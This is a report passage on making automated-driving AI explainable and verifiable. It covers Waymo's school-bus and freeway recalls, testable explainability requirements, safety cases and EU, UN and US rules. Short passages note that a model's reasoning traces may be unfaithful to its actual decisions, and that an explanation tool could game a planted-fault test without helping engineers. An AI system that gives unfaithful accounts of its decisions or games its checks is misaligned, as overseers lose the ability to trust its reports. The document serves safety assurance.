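Retraining makes these checks harder. When a developer edits code, a comparison of the two versions shows exactly which lines changed, and engineers can trace which other parts use them. Retraining can change millions of numbers in the network, and no one can tell from them which behaviour has changed. The improvement may not come from the new dusk scenes, since retraining a network can change its results by chance. To find out, engineers can train another copy with the same number of extra daytime scenes. If both copies detect the woman promptly, a shortage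 of dusk scenes was probably not the cause.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

US drivers must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, several Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. In the Atlanta incident that led NHTSA to open an investigation that October, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm while children were getting off.

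Waymo explained the fault in a filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. Those features had caused no known problem of this kind until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move.

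A change to prediction had therefore exposed a fault in how the car weighed its goals, although the features involved were older. If engineers had retested only the predictions, they could have found them more accurate than before and still missed the new behaviour.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while studying a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. The company installed an update on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update was meant to stop the software from prioritizing clearing the way over its duty to stay stopped. The filing mentions "successful validation" but does not describe the tests or specify whether engineers edited code, retrained a network or both. The same release contained other improvements to driving around school buses, so any later change in the number of incidents can't be attributed to one correction.

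The filing reports no collisions and 12 citations linked to the fault, all from before the update was complete. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said in December that it believed its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

### Incidents after the fix

Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents by late January, some of them after the recall. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing as saying that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. It will use the query to assess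 whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so the query is not a finding that the fix failed.

The majority alone doesn't show that the fix failed either. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November, and roughly 35 weeks of school followed before the query. If the fix had cut incidents from three a week to one, there would still have been more after it (35) than before (27).

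Waymo says in its defence that it has received no citations since March, but this makes a less favourable reading possible. If all the later incidents happened before March, they fell within about 12 school weeks. They could then be the majority only if the weekly rate dropped by no more than about a quarter. But citations undercount incidents, since the first known incident in Waymo's own filing, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to one.

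A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each car encountered a stopped school bus, but the answer isn't in the public filings. By the same arithmetic as for road deaths, 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation would give 95 per cent confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000.

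The best public account of a later incident is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

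The November update could have worked as intended and still not prevented this incident. Waymo's filing had described a car whose software concluded without human input that it was in the way, whereas this car moved after a person gave a wrong answer to its query. The NTSB report doesn't explain why the car sent the query. It may have failed to recognise the lights and stop arms, in which case engineers should examine perception. Or it may have recognised them and sent the query anyway, in which case engineers should investigate why one wrong answer could override what the car had detected. The NTSB is still investigating and has not published a probable cause.

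### The freeway recalls

Waymo's freeway recalls also involve a failure that returned after a correction. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

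According to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), Waymo reported a recall on 12 June, while it was still developing the remedy. It began updating the cars four days later and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that cars entered closed lanes again that autumn, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November. California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

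On 19 November, Waymo filed one recall for the closed lanes and another for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. The table compares these two recalls with the two earlier ones. The descriptions of the November recalls come from Rivers and from Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

| Recall | Vehicles | Stated cause | Remedy |
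|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | After a change in prediction, the software put clearing the way above staying stopped | Software update, completed 17 November 2025 |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | The software put avoiding other hazards first "and/or" failed to recognise the zone | Better recognition, changed priorities and lower speeds, on all cars by 29 June 2026 |
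| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | "Unusual circumstances", with no cause inside the software reported | None by 30 November; the cars stay off freeways |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | A car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed | Software update, completed 6 November 2026 |

The "and/or" in the June filing covers two faults. A car may have recognised the closed lane and entered it to avoid something else, or it may not have recognised the closure. Waymo's update addressed both, which is sensible when people are working on the road. But engineers can't tell from the filing which fault caused which incident, or whether one of the repairs failed in the autumn. The November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not, and neither Rivers nor Claims Journal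 reports which generation was involved in the new incidents.

The school-bus and June filings both describe software that put the wrong goal first. This may be a coincidence, or the planner may have a general weakness in weighing competing goals. If the weakness is general, correcting one pair of goals at a time would be slow, since ten goals can conflict in 45 pairs. Waymo's engineers could look for such a weakness by staging goal conflicts that have not yet caused an incident.

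The manual traffic recall suggests a more specific test. The software may have discarded the officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight, much as Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's tracking history in Tempe. The public accounts don't confirm this cause, but if it is correct, engineers should be able to reproduce the failure by hiding the officer for one second, then two, then five.

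Keeping the cars off freeways is the easiest of these remedies to verify, because engineers only have to check where the cars drive. Waymo took a similar interim measure in a 2026 recall over flooded roads, when, according to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Such limits protect people while engineers look for the cause, but they don't help engineers find it.

### What internal evidence would settle

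The public filings show that the school-bus failures continued after the fix, but not whether Waymo's engineers understood the software too poorly to repair it. The failures could have continued for several reasons, each of which would leave different evidence inside the system.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The repair did not cover every case of the original fault | Recordings from after 17 November in which the software again decided that it was in the way before driving on |
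| A different weakness had the same result | Recordings without that decision, but with an undetected stop arm or a wrong remote answer |
| A later release brought the fault back | A scene that the November 2025 version passes and a later version fails |

Any of these could happen to a team that understood its software well. To show that poor insight was responsible, an investigator would also need the records Waymo's engineers made before the release, including the causes they considered, the internal changes they predicted and the scenes they tested. If the engineers knew that a wrong remote answer could send a car past a bus and accepted that risk, the January incident resulted from a judgment about safety. If they had no way to find out what could make a stopped car start moving, they lacked the insight needed for the repair.

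NHTSA requested much of this evidence during its first investigation. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for video of each incident, synchronised with the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users, and for a short explanation of the car's decision. If the behaviour was "not fully interpretable" from the video, NHTSA asked Waymo to add views of the perception, planning or other elements that had influenced it. NHTSA also asked for relevant software changes since March 2020 and for all related tests, whether finished, under way or planned.

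It did not ask Waymo to run new tests. The most useful test would replay each later incident on the August 2025 release, on the November release, and on a version with only the correction for blocking priority vehicles. If the car drives on too early with the August release but stays stopped with the correction alone, the correction works in that scene. If it drives on too early in all three versions, either the correction doesn't cover that scene or the fault has another cause, and the recorded decisions would show which.

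## Writing an explainability requirement that can be tested

A lawyer and a perception developer could easily disagree about what NHTSA's request to Waymo for extra views of any behaviour that was "not fully interpretable" covers. The requirement "the system shall be explainable" has the same problem. One tester might pass the car in the late stop at dusk because its object list shows when the woman first appeared. Another might fail it because nobody knows why the network gave her low confidence scores, and the requirement gives no basis for deciding which tester is right.

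In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) investigated how engineers could specify and verify explainability as they do speed or security. A non-functional requirement concerns how well a system works rather than which functions it has. They noted that people who demand explainability often leave it unclear what they mean. They define a system as explainable only to a particular group of people, in a particular context, and with respect to a particular aspect of whatever needs explaining. Some means, such as a replay tool, must be able to produce an explanation that makes any typical member of the group understand that aspect. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compare this definition with later ones in *In Terms of Explainability*. Because understanding is hard to observe directly, Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of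 Explainable Systems*, suggest measuring its effects, such as whether an engineer can locate and fix a bug after receiving the explanation.

Leue and colleagues add to the definition that the information must be provably correct and must measurably improve understanding. Engineers can't meet the first condition for most driving networks, because they would have to deduce the explanation from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, and they have no such model of what a large trained network has learned. But they can plant faults with known causes and measure how often an explanation leads to the right cause.

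The table breaks a requirement into seven parts. The right-hand column is an illustration with invented figures, for a company with a modular system.

| Part | Vague wording | Wording that engineers can test |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs to know | Developers | An on-call engineer who has completed the standard training |
| What | The cause | The module in which the fault arose |
| About which event | Unexpected behaviour | Any recorded collision, late stop or traffic violation |
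| For which decision | To improve the system | Which team receives the fault |
| How fast | Quickly | Within 60 minutes of receiving the recording |
| How accurately | Reliably | Correctly in at least 90 per cent of cases |
| How this is checked | By review | On 50 planted faults, with 95 per cent confidence |

Much of this follows general advice on writing requirements. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) derived ten rules from the literature, three interviews and a survey of 20 practitioners. They recommend stating the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome, and avoiding words such as "fast", "appropriate" and "intuitive". The survey participants also considered correctness important, but the researchers left it out of the rules because nobody can judge from the wording alone whether a requirement meets the real need.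 For example, a well-worded requirement to name the faulty module is still a poor one if the on-call engineer needs to know whether to stop the fleet.

### Testing the on-call engineer's requirement

Testers put one fault at a time into copies of the software, record the resulting failures and give the recordings to engineers who don't know where the faults are. The engineers try to locate each fault, and an answer after 60 minutes counts as wrong.

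A score of 45 out of 50 doesn't show that the engineers would be right in 90 per cent of future cases, because engineers who are right only 85 per cent of the time would score 45 or more in about one test in five. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 90 per cent, the score must be so high that engineers with a true rate of 90 per cent would reach it less than 5 per cent of the time.

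The chance that they would get at least 49 right is

0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.9⁴⁹ × 0.1 = 0.005 + 0.029 = 0.034

The first term is the chance of no mistakes, and the second is the chance of exactly one, which could occur on any of the 50 faults. The total is below 0.05, so 49 correct answers are enough. For a score of at least 48, the chance of exactly two mistakes has to be added. There are 1,225 ways to choose two faults out of 50, which gives

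0.034 + 1,225 × 0.9⁴⁸ × 0.1² = 0.034 + 0.078 = 0.112

Engineers who only just reach 90 per cent would score 48 or more in about one test in nine, so 48 correct answers don't show that the requirement is met.

A team that is right 95 per cent of the time would pass this small test only 28 per cent of the time. With 200 faults, the pass mark would be 188, and the same team would pass about 80 per cent of the time. But 200 faults could take up to 200 hours of engineers' time, so the company has to weigh that time against the risk of rejecting a useful tool.

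The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the planted faults resemble real ones. If 40 of the 50 faults were in perception, someone who always answered "perception" would get 40 right without looking at the recordings. Testers can model the faults on the company's past failures and spread them across the modules. They should also give the same recordings to a second group of engineers who don't have the new explanation tool. If that group also gets 49 right, the company has shown that its engineers are good at finding faults, but not that the tool helps them.

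An end-to-end model has no separate modules to name, so the company could instead require the engineer to find out whether the model failed to detect something or detected it and chose a bad path. Testers would then need to plant both kinds of fault, for example by training one copy of the network without dusk scenes and another on recordings in which the driver brakes late.

### Requirements for the safety and verification engineers

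The safety engineer needs to know where to set a limit. An illustrative requirement for pedestrians at dusk might be:

*Within five working days of each release, the safety engineer must be able to state the lowest contrast between clothing and background at which perception detects a pedestrian within 0.3 seconds in at least 99 per cent of encounters, in order to set the operational design domain.*

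To check the answer, testers run 300 varied simulated encounters at the stated contrast. The answer passes only if no detection is late, a threshold based on the same arithmetic as for staged encounters. But an engineer could pass this check by naming a needlessly high contrast, and the company would then keep its cars off streets where they are safe. To prevent this, testers run another 300 encounters at a contrast 10 per cent lower and require at least seven late detections. If the true rate of late detections at the lower contrast were only 1 per cent, testers would see seven or more about 3 per cent of the time.

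A car with poor detection can satisfy this requirement if the engineer correctly identifies where detection fails. The company needs a separate performance requirement to keep such a car off the road.

The verification engineer has to decide whether to accept a passed test:

*Within two working days, the verification engineer must be able to determine whether a network that passed its braking tests relied on an object other than the pedestrian, and name that object, in order to accept or reject the tests.*

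For this check, developers train 14 copies of the network to rely on a planted cue, such as the white van from the test track, a traffic cone or a shop sign, and another 14 without one. The engineer must classify all 28 correctly without being told which are which. Since 0.8¹⁴ is 0.044, a perfect score on the first group gives 95 per cent confidence that the engineer would find at least 80 per cent of such cues. A perfect score on the second group gives the same confidence that the engineer would clear at least 80 per cent of networks without a planted cue.

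Networks in the second group may have learned a cue that nobody planted. If the engineer reports such a cue, testers should remove it from the scene and check whether the braking changes before they count the answer as wrong. Heat maps alone would probably not be enough to pass, because Adebayo and colleagues found attributions ineffective for discovering cues that people weren't already looking for.

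### Where practitioners get stuck

Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*) observed eight practitioners in a study at the lorry manufacturer Daimler Truck as they tried to write and check explainability requirements for Active Side Guard Assist. This system helps prevent collisions at the side of a lorry. Because it assists the driver rather than replacing them, many of the explanations it needs are for the driver.

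The practitioners worked in three groups, each using a different technique, and thought aloud. They first identified what needed explaining, then wrote the requirements, and finally checked them. The researchers merged the groups' results after the first step and reshuffled the groups for the second.

| Step | Technique | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what people need | Interviews | Participants understood "explanation" differently and had no shared terms |
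| | Brainstorming | Discussion drifted to familiar qualities such as performance, and a few people dominated |
| | Task analysis, which breaks work into steps | Participants couldn't tell where in the work an explanation belonged |
| Writing the requirements | Structured sentences | Requirements overlapped, varied in level of detail and were hard to test |
| | Use case diagrams, which show who uses which function | Explainability affects many functions, so the diagrams left parts of it out, along with pass criteria |
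| | Softgoal graphs, which show how qualities help or hinder one another | The graphs became complicated and required an early understanding of the whole system |
| Checking the requirements | Structured user feedback | Requirements were too vague to measure |
| | Walkthroughs | Discussion centred on wording, and participants had trouble tracing requirements to their origins |
| | Checks against regulations | Legal terms were ambiguous, and transparency conflicted with confidentiality |

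These results are preliminary, and the researchers have not yet tested the method they are developing from them. Only two or three people used each technique, so the study can't show which technique is best. The groups in the last step also started with vague requirements, and no checking technique could have supplied a missing pass mark. A comparison with an ordinary requirement, such as a maximum braking delay, would show how many of the difficulties are specific to explainability.

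Earlier interviews suggest that other companies have the same problem. For *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people at five companies that work on perception for automated driving and driver assistance. Participants found it hard to turn a requirement on the whole vehicle into requirements on a network and its training data. One wondered whether recognising 99 per cent of objects was enough. Another explained that when a performance measure falls short, it isn't easy to find the module responsible, which is the problem the on-call requirement addresses. Participants typically put getting the system working ahead of explainability. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, so priorities may have changed since.

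Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 machine-learning practitioners at 11 companies. Seven complained that there was no standard approach. Four worked in the car industry and a fifth supplied AI for autonomous driving. The researchers recorded no standard practice for any of these five. Some used tools such as SHAP, but a tool doesn't determine what an engineer must be able to find out with it.

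### IEEE 7001 and ISO/IEC TS 6254

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out levels of transparency for autonomous systems of all kinds. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the same groups for the published version and also gives five levels for each.

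The draft's levels for accident investigators are the most useful for driving systems. In the simplified version for robots, level 1 is a device that records the robot's surroundings. Level 2 is a timestamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors. Level 3 adds high-level decisions and a standard format, level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log.

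A tester checks only whether the property required for each level is present, so two testers would usually agree. But a system could have a complete log that no engineer can interpret within an hour. A vision-language-action model that saves its reasoning traces might appear to reach level 4 even if its path doesn't depend on them. The draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a decision, so such traces shouldn't count. But a tester who only looks for a record of reasons won't discover that the path doesn't depend on them.

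The draft treats developers as people who apply the standard and has no scale for what they need to know. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading. A company could usefully require its recordings to meet level 3 or 4, then add its own requirement for what engineers must be able to do with them.

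The other document, TS 6254, is a technical specification published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It describes methods for making AI systems explainable and gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives at each stage of a system's life. This could help a company choose between, say, a heat map and a what-if test. The scope statement includes no pass marks. As with the explainability annex in ISO/PAS 8800, engineers still have to decide who must find out what, and how accurately.

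### Components that suppliers keep confidential

A manufacturer may buy its pedestrian detector from a supplier that won't reveal the network or its training data. Interviewees told Habibullah and colleagues about joint reviews in which manufacturers examine a supplier's safety argument in detail. However, one interviewee said that choosing a satellite positioning supplier still took a "leap of faith", because none had shown him a study supporting its safety claims.

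The supplier has to provide relatively little to meet the on-call requirement. To show that the detector missed the woman, an engineer needs the detector's input images, the objects it reported, the times of both and the software version. The supplier can share all of this without revealing how the network works.

The manufacturer needs the supplier's help to find out why the detector missed a pedestrian. A contract could require the supplier to rerun the detector on the recorded images within two working days and return the confidence scores for every possible pedestrian, including those below the detection threshold. The supplier has a commercial reason to blame another component, so the manufacturer should occasionally send recordings with a known cause, such as images it has darkened itself, and check whether the supplier identifies that cause.

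These terms are easiest to obtain before the manufacturer chooses a supplier. One participant in the same interviews described giving suppliers safety requirements they must meet to win the project. The manufacturer could include explainability among these requirements.

### What the requirement costs

According to *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) found that explanations can make a system easier to understand but may also harm its performance and security and raise development costs. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022) lists precision among the other qualities that may suffer.

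If producing an explanation delayed braking by a tenth of a second, a car at 40 kilometres an hour would travel another 1.1 metres, enough to hit the woman in the late stop. None of the three requirements above needs an explanation while the car is moving, so engineers can compute the explanations afterwards from recordings. The car only has to save the necessary signals without slowing down the driving software.

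**Storage.** Suppose a car has eight cameras, each producing ten two-megapixel colour images a second. Without compression, they generate about 1.7 terabytes an hour. An object list with 200 entries of 100 bytes, saved ten times a second, takes up 0.7 gigabytes an hour. A company could therefore keep every object list but save full images only around certain events. The list of events in the requirement should determine what triggers a full recording. If only hard braking did, the company would lose the images from failures in which the car drives on without braking hard, as Waymo's cars did past school buses.

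Winfield and colleagues note that transparency can conflict with security and privacy. A detailed log may help an attacker find a weakness, and the vehicle's images show people who never agreed to be recorded. The company can give access only to the engineers named in the requirement and set a date for deleting the images.

**Driving performance.** Five of the 14 practitioners in the 2024 interviews by Habiba and colleagues described a conflict between explainability and other qualities, such as accuracy. This conflict isn't inevitable, since Look's textbook planners drove better than UniAD's learned one while using only readable outputs. But a company that changes its driving model to make it easier to explain should repeat its safety tests, because the changed model may crash more often.

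**Passing the test without helping the engineer.** Bohlender and Köhl warn that an engineer who receives a ready-made fix may repair a bug without understanding it. Similarly, a tool might learn to recognise the 50 planted faults and display the right module every time, so the on-call engineer would pass the test but be no better prepared for a new fault. Testers can make this harder by keeping the faults secret and replacing them for each release.

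The company should also compare the test results with real failures. For each failure, it can record which module the on-call engineer named and where the developers eventually found the fault. If engineers score 49 out of 50 in the test but send a third of real faults to the wrong team, the planted faults are too easy or too unlike the real ones.

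## Explanations as evidence for an outside assessor

An assessor who decides whether a car may go on the road can't use explanations as a developer does. Suppose a heat-map tool identifies the true cause of six out of ten failures. A developer can remove the highlighted object from each scene, run the scene again and discard the four heat maps that turn out to be wrong. An assessor who receives the same ten heat maps in a file can't tell which four are wrong.

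The assessor also needs the evidence to be complete. Finding that a white van triggered the braking is useful to a developer, even if the network also relies on three other cues. But a list of cues that may have gaps is little help to an assessor who has to rule such cues out.

### What 15 experts thought

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI certification and explanation methods. All came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers found them through their own networks and rated their expertise in each field from 0 to 4. Six had the top rating for certification and five for AI and its explanation, but only one had both.

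The interviewees agreed that transparency matters in development, and many had used explanations to find errors, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible or understand their data better. SHAP was a common choice because it is free and easy to use, although they doubted its reliability. Almost all thought nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies.

They disagreed about how much explanations would contribute to certification. Some expected them to play a minor part, either because performance thresholds already exist or because explanations of complex systems can't be robust or complete enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification is meant to prevent harmful defects, so it should include a method that exposes them. Even they regarded explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing, formal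 verification and human inspectors. Their argument is a good reason to use explanations to look for defects before certification, but it doesn't show that an explanation can prove no defects remain.

Two interviewees raised the more basic problem that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but have no process for checking whether it is correct. They can usually trust the record of a brake test, because it is wrong only if somebody made a mistake or lied. An explanation can be wrong even when everybody has followed the procedure, as with the heat maps that stayed much the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. Fresz and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which is hardly possible with current methods, or that certifiers could examine how the manufacturer produced them, which takes deep knowledge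 of AI.

Another interviewee named two assumptions behind ordinary software testing that learned systems break. The "uniformity hypothesis" is that one test can represent a whole class of similar inputs. If a program contains the rule "brake when an obstacle is closer than 30 metres", tests at 10, 29 and 31 metres cover most of what could go wrong. A network contains no such rule, so passing a test with a dark grey coat doesn't guarantee passing one with a black coat. The "competent programmer hypothesis" is that a competent person wrote the safety-related software, so it doesn't fail in completely unpredictable ways. Nobody wrote the network's decision rule, and its errors may look random.

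The interviews were about AI in general, not driving. The researchers withheld details of the participants' backgrounds to protect their anonymity. They argue that more interviews would have added little because the main opinions converged. But people from the same networks may agree because they know the same work, and officials who approve vehicles might have answered differently.

Later publications have given explanations a more definite place in certification. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list causal arguments and "mechanistic" evidence among the possible contents of a safety case. They also propose a validator, which government bodies or accredited outsiders could use to verify that evidence is authentic. This would only partly answer the two interviewees, since an authentic heat map can still mislead. For driving,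 Priyadershi and colleagues have scored explanation methods against the safety standards, but by type of output rather than correctness.

### An explanation inside a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. As Lee and colleagues explain, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the reason those facts support the claim. Engineers also look for "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it.

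*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable arguments for vision-language-action models that take instructions from people. Such a model might obey an instruction to reverse without checking what is behind the car. The researchers call their approach RAISE and apply it to SimLingo, a research model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator.

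They start with a hazard analysis that lists five functions of SimLingo and nine driving scenarios, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. For each scenario, they work out what could happen if a function fails. They also include the expected result when the car follows a safe instruction, which a hazard analysis normally leaves out. The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. Two of the claims beneath it are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. The patterns divide each of these by scenario until the claims are specific enough to support with evidence.

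According to the safety case, SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator, so even a complete version of the case would not cover real streets. In the last step of RAISE, engineers search the system's documents for evidence to support each of the lowest-level claims. The procedure has no separate step for testing whether that evidence is correct, the gap the two interviewees described. One of SimLingo's five listed functions is to comment on the driving scene, but these comments, like any reasoning trace, may be unfaithful.

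The researchers leave explainability for future work, so the table extends one branch of their case with an invented explanation and invented test results. In this example, a passenger says "speed up" while a pedestrian is in the road.

| Part of the safety case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use |
| Claim about instructions | It rejects dangerous instructions |
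| Claim about this scenario | It refuses to speed up when a pedestrian is in its path |
| Evidence from tests | It refused in all 300 varied simulated encounters |
| Evidence from explanations | In all 300, its text gave the pedestrian as the reason |
| Argument | Because the pedestrian caused the refusals, the car will also refuse on streets unlike those in the tests |
| Possible rebuttal | Every test scene had a marked crossing, and the car may refuse to speed up at any crossing |

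If the rebuttal is right, the 300 texts are unfaithful, even though each mentions a pedestrian who is really there. The test results remain true, but they support only a claim about marked crossings. Suppose testers remove the markings and repeat the 300 encounters, and the car speeds up in 45 of them, a failure rate of about 15 per cent away from crossings. If a fifth of all encounters happen away from crossings, the car would obey the dangerous instruction in about 3 per cent of encounters overall (0.2 × 0.15), whereas the first 300 runs suggested a rate below 1 per cent. The company can then no longer claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, so the top claim fails too.

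The company could retrain the model and repeat both sets of runs. If the car then refuses with and without the markings, the runs support the claim directly, and the company could delete the texts from the safety case without weakening it. The texts would have been more useful if some had mentioned the crossing, because engineers would have known what to remove from the scene.

### What the EU lets authorities see

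In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of automated vehicle before the manufacturer can put it on the market. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. It is in force, but most of these vehicles still fall under a scheme limited to 1,500 registrations per type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible only for automated valet parking.

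The manufacturer gives the authority a package of documents and keeps its confidential analyses available for inspection, for example at its own engineering site. The authority spot-checks whether the safety argument is understandable and logical, and whether the manufacturer has put it into practice. It must also carry out or witness tests on a track and on the road, and check how the system reacts to simulated faults in individual units. Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and the predecessor of ISO 21448. The section on their competence doesn't mention machine learning, although assessors would need to understand it to judge how a manufacturer produced an explanation.

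The rule comes closest to requiring an explanation of how the system works when it requires a list of all input variables and a description of how each one affects the system's behaviour. For a hand-written planner, this could be a useful table of distances and braking responses. For an end-to-end model, a manufacturer could write that the network uses the front camera image to plan a path, which is true but wouldn't help anyone investigate the late stop at dusk. The rule doesn't specify how detailed or accurate the description must be, so the authority has to decide whether to accept it.

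The car must also record 17 kinds of event, including collisions, system failures and the start of emergency manoeuvres. Each record contains the time, the position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason for the event. The required contents don't include the object list or the planned paths. A reason such as "pedestrian in path" would meet the wording but wouldn't show why the car reacted late. The timestamp may be off by a second in either direction, which equals the delay in the late stop.

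After approval, the manufacturer must report without delay any crash that causes injury or serious damage, and European Commission rules let authorities request the data behind the manufacturer's reports. The late stop caused neither, so it would probably reach the authority only as part of an annual total. However, if the manufacturer changed the system to remove a significant safety problem, it would have to report the change within a month.

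The EU therefore requires records of events and explanations of the system's design, but not an explanation of why a network made a particular decision.

### The UN rules and US practice

UN News (2026) reported that common rules for automated driving were adopted in June. They require audited safety management systems and set strict criteria for the credibility of test environments. One of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives those countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027, and it fails if more than a fifth of them object. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking.

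Under both texts, the manufacturer must show in a safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The relevant authority reviews this case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley adds that, under the global regulation, authorities may require demonstrations, audits or further tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that, according to the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes the quality of the evidence in the safety case especially important.

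An April proposal for the UN Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. Such images would have helped in the dusk case, but they would not explain the system's behaviour, and the Tempe crash showed that video alone can mislead investigators.

The drafting group has only begun to discuss what to require of end-to-end models. In October 2026, Japan warned that it is hard to inspect these models' decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the root causes of their accidents, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises official papers on vehicle rules. Japan proposed that the group identify the problems, discuss whether such models need their own requirements, and then amend the rules. Proposals from this second phase are due by January 2029. Britain has found requirements in the UN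 Regulation with no matching assessment instructions. A guidance document on evidence, due for adoption in March 2027, may fill some of these gaps.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes if it suspects a defect. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency is updating its voluntary guidance and may include a chapter on safety cases, but the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. During an investigation, NHTSA can ask for more than the EU requires cars to record. It asked Waymo for planned paths and extra views of hard-to-interpret behaviour, which came close to requiring an explanation of a decision, but it did so only after Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses.

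| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Main evidence for the authority | Explanation of a network's single decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with limited numbers for most uses | Documents, inspections, tests, recorded events and reports | Not required; a "reason" for recorded events, as appropriate |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Objection period still open | Safety case, audits, tests and monitoring in service | No specific requirements yet for end-to-end models |
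| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted; needs national rulemaking | Safety case, audits, demonstrations and tests | No specific requirements yet for end-to-end models |
| US federal practice | Self-certification; voluntary guidance under revision | Data and documents that NHTSA requests in an investigation | Possible on request, after a suspected defect |

### How an assessor could check explanations

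An assessor can test a company's explanations individually rather than accept or reject them as a whole. Suppose the company has named a cause for each of 2,000 hard stops. The assessor picks some at random, and the company reruns each one in a simulator without the stated cause. If the stated cause is a parked van, for example, the car should no longer brake hard once the van is removed.

Ten checks would be too few. If one explanation in ten were wrong, ten checks would still find no error 35 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic as for staged encounters, 29 checks without an error give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than a tenth of the explanations would fail the same test. The EU rule sets no number for its spot checks, but it requires manufacturers to be able to repeat simulations exactly, even when their models contain random elements, which makes such reruns easier to interpret.

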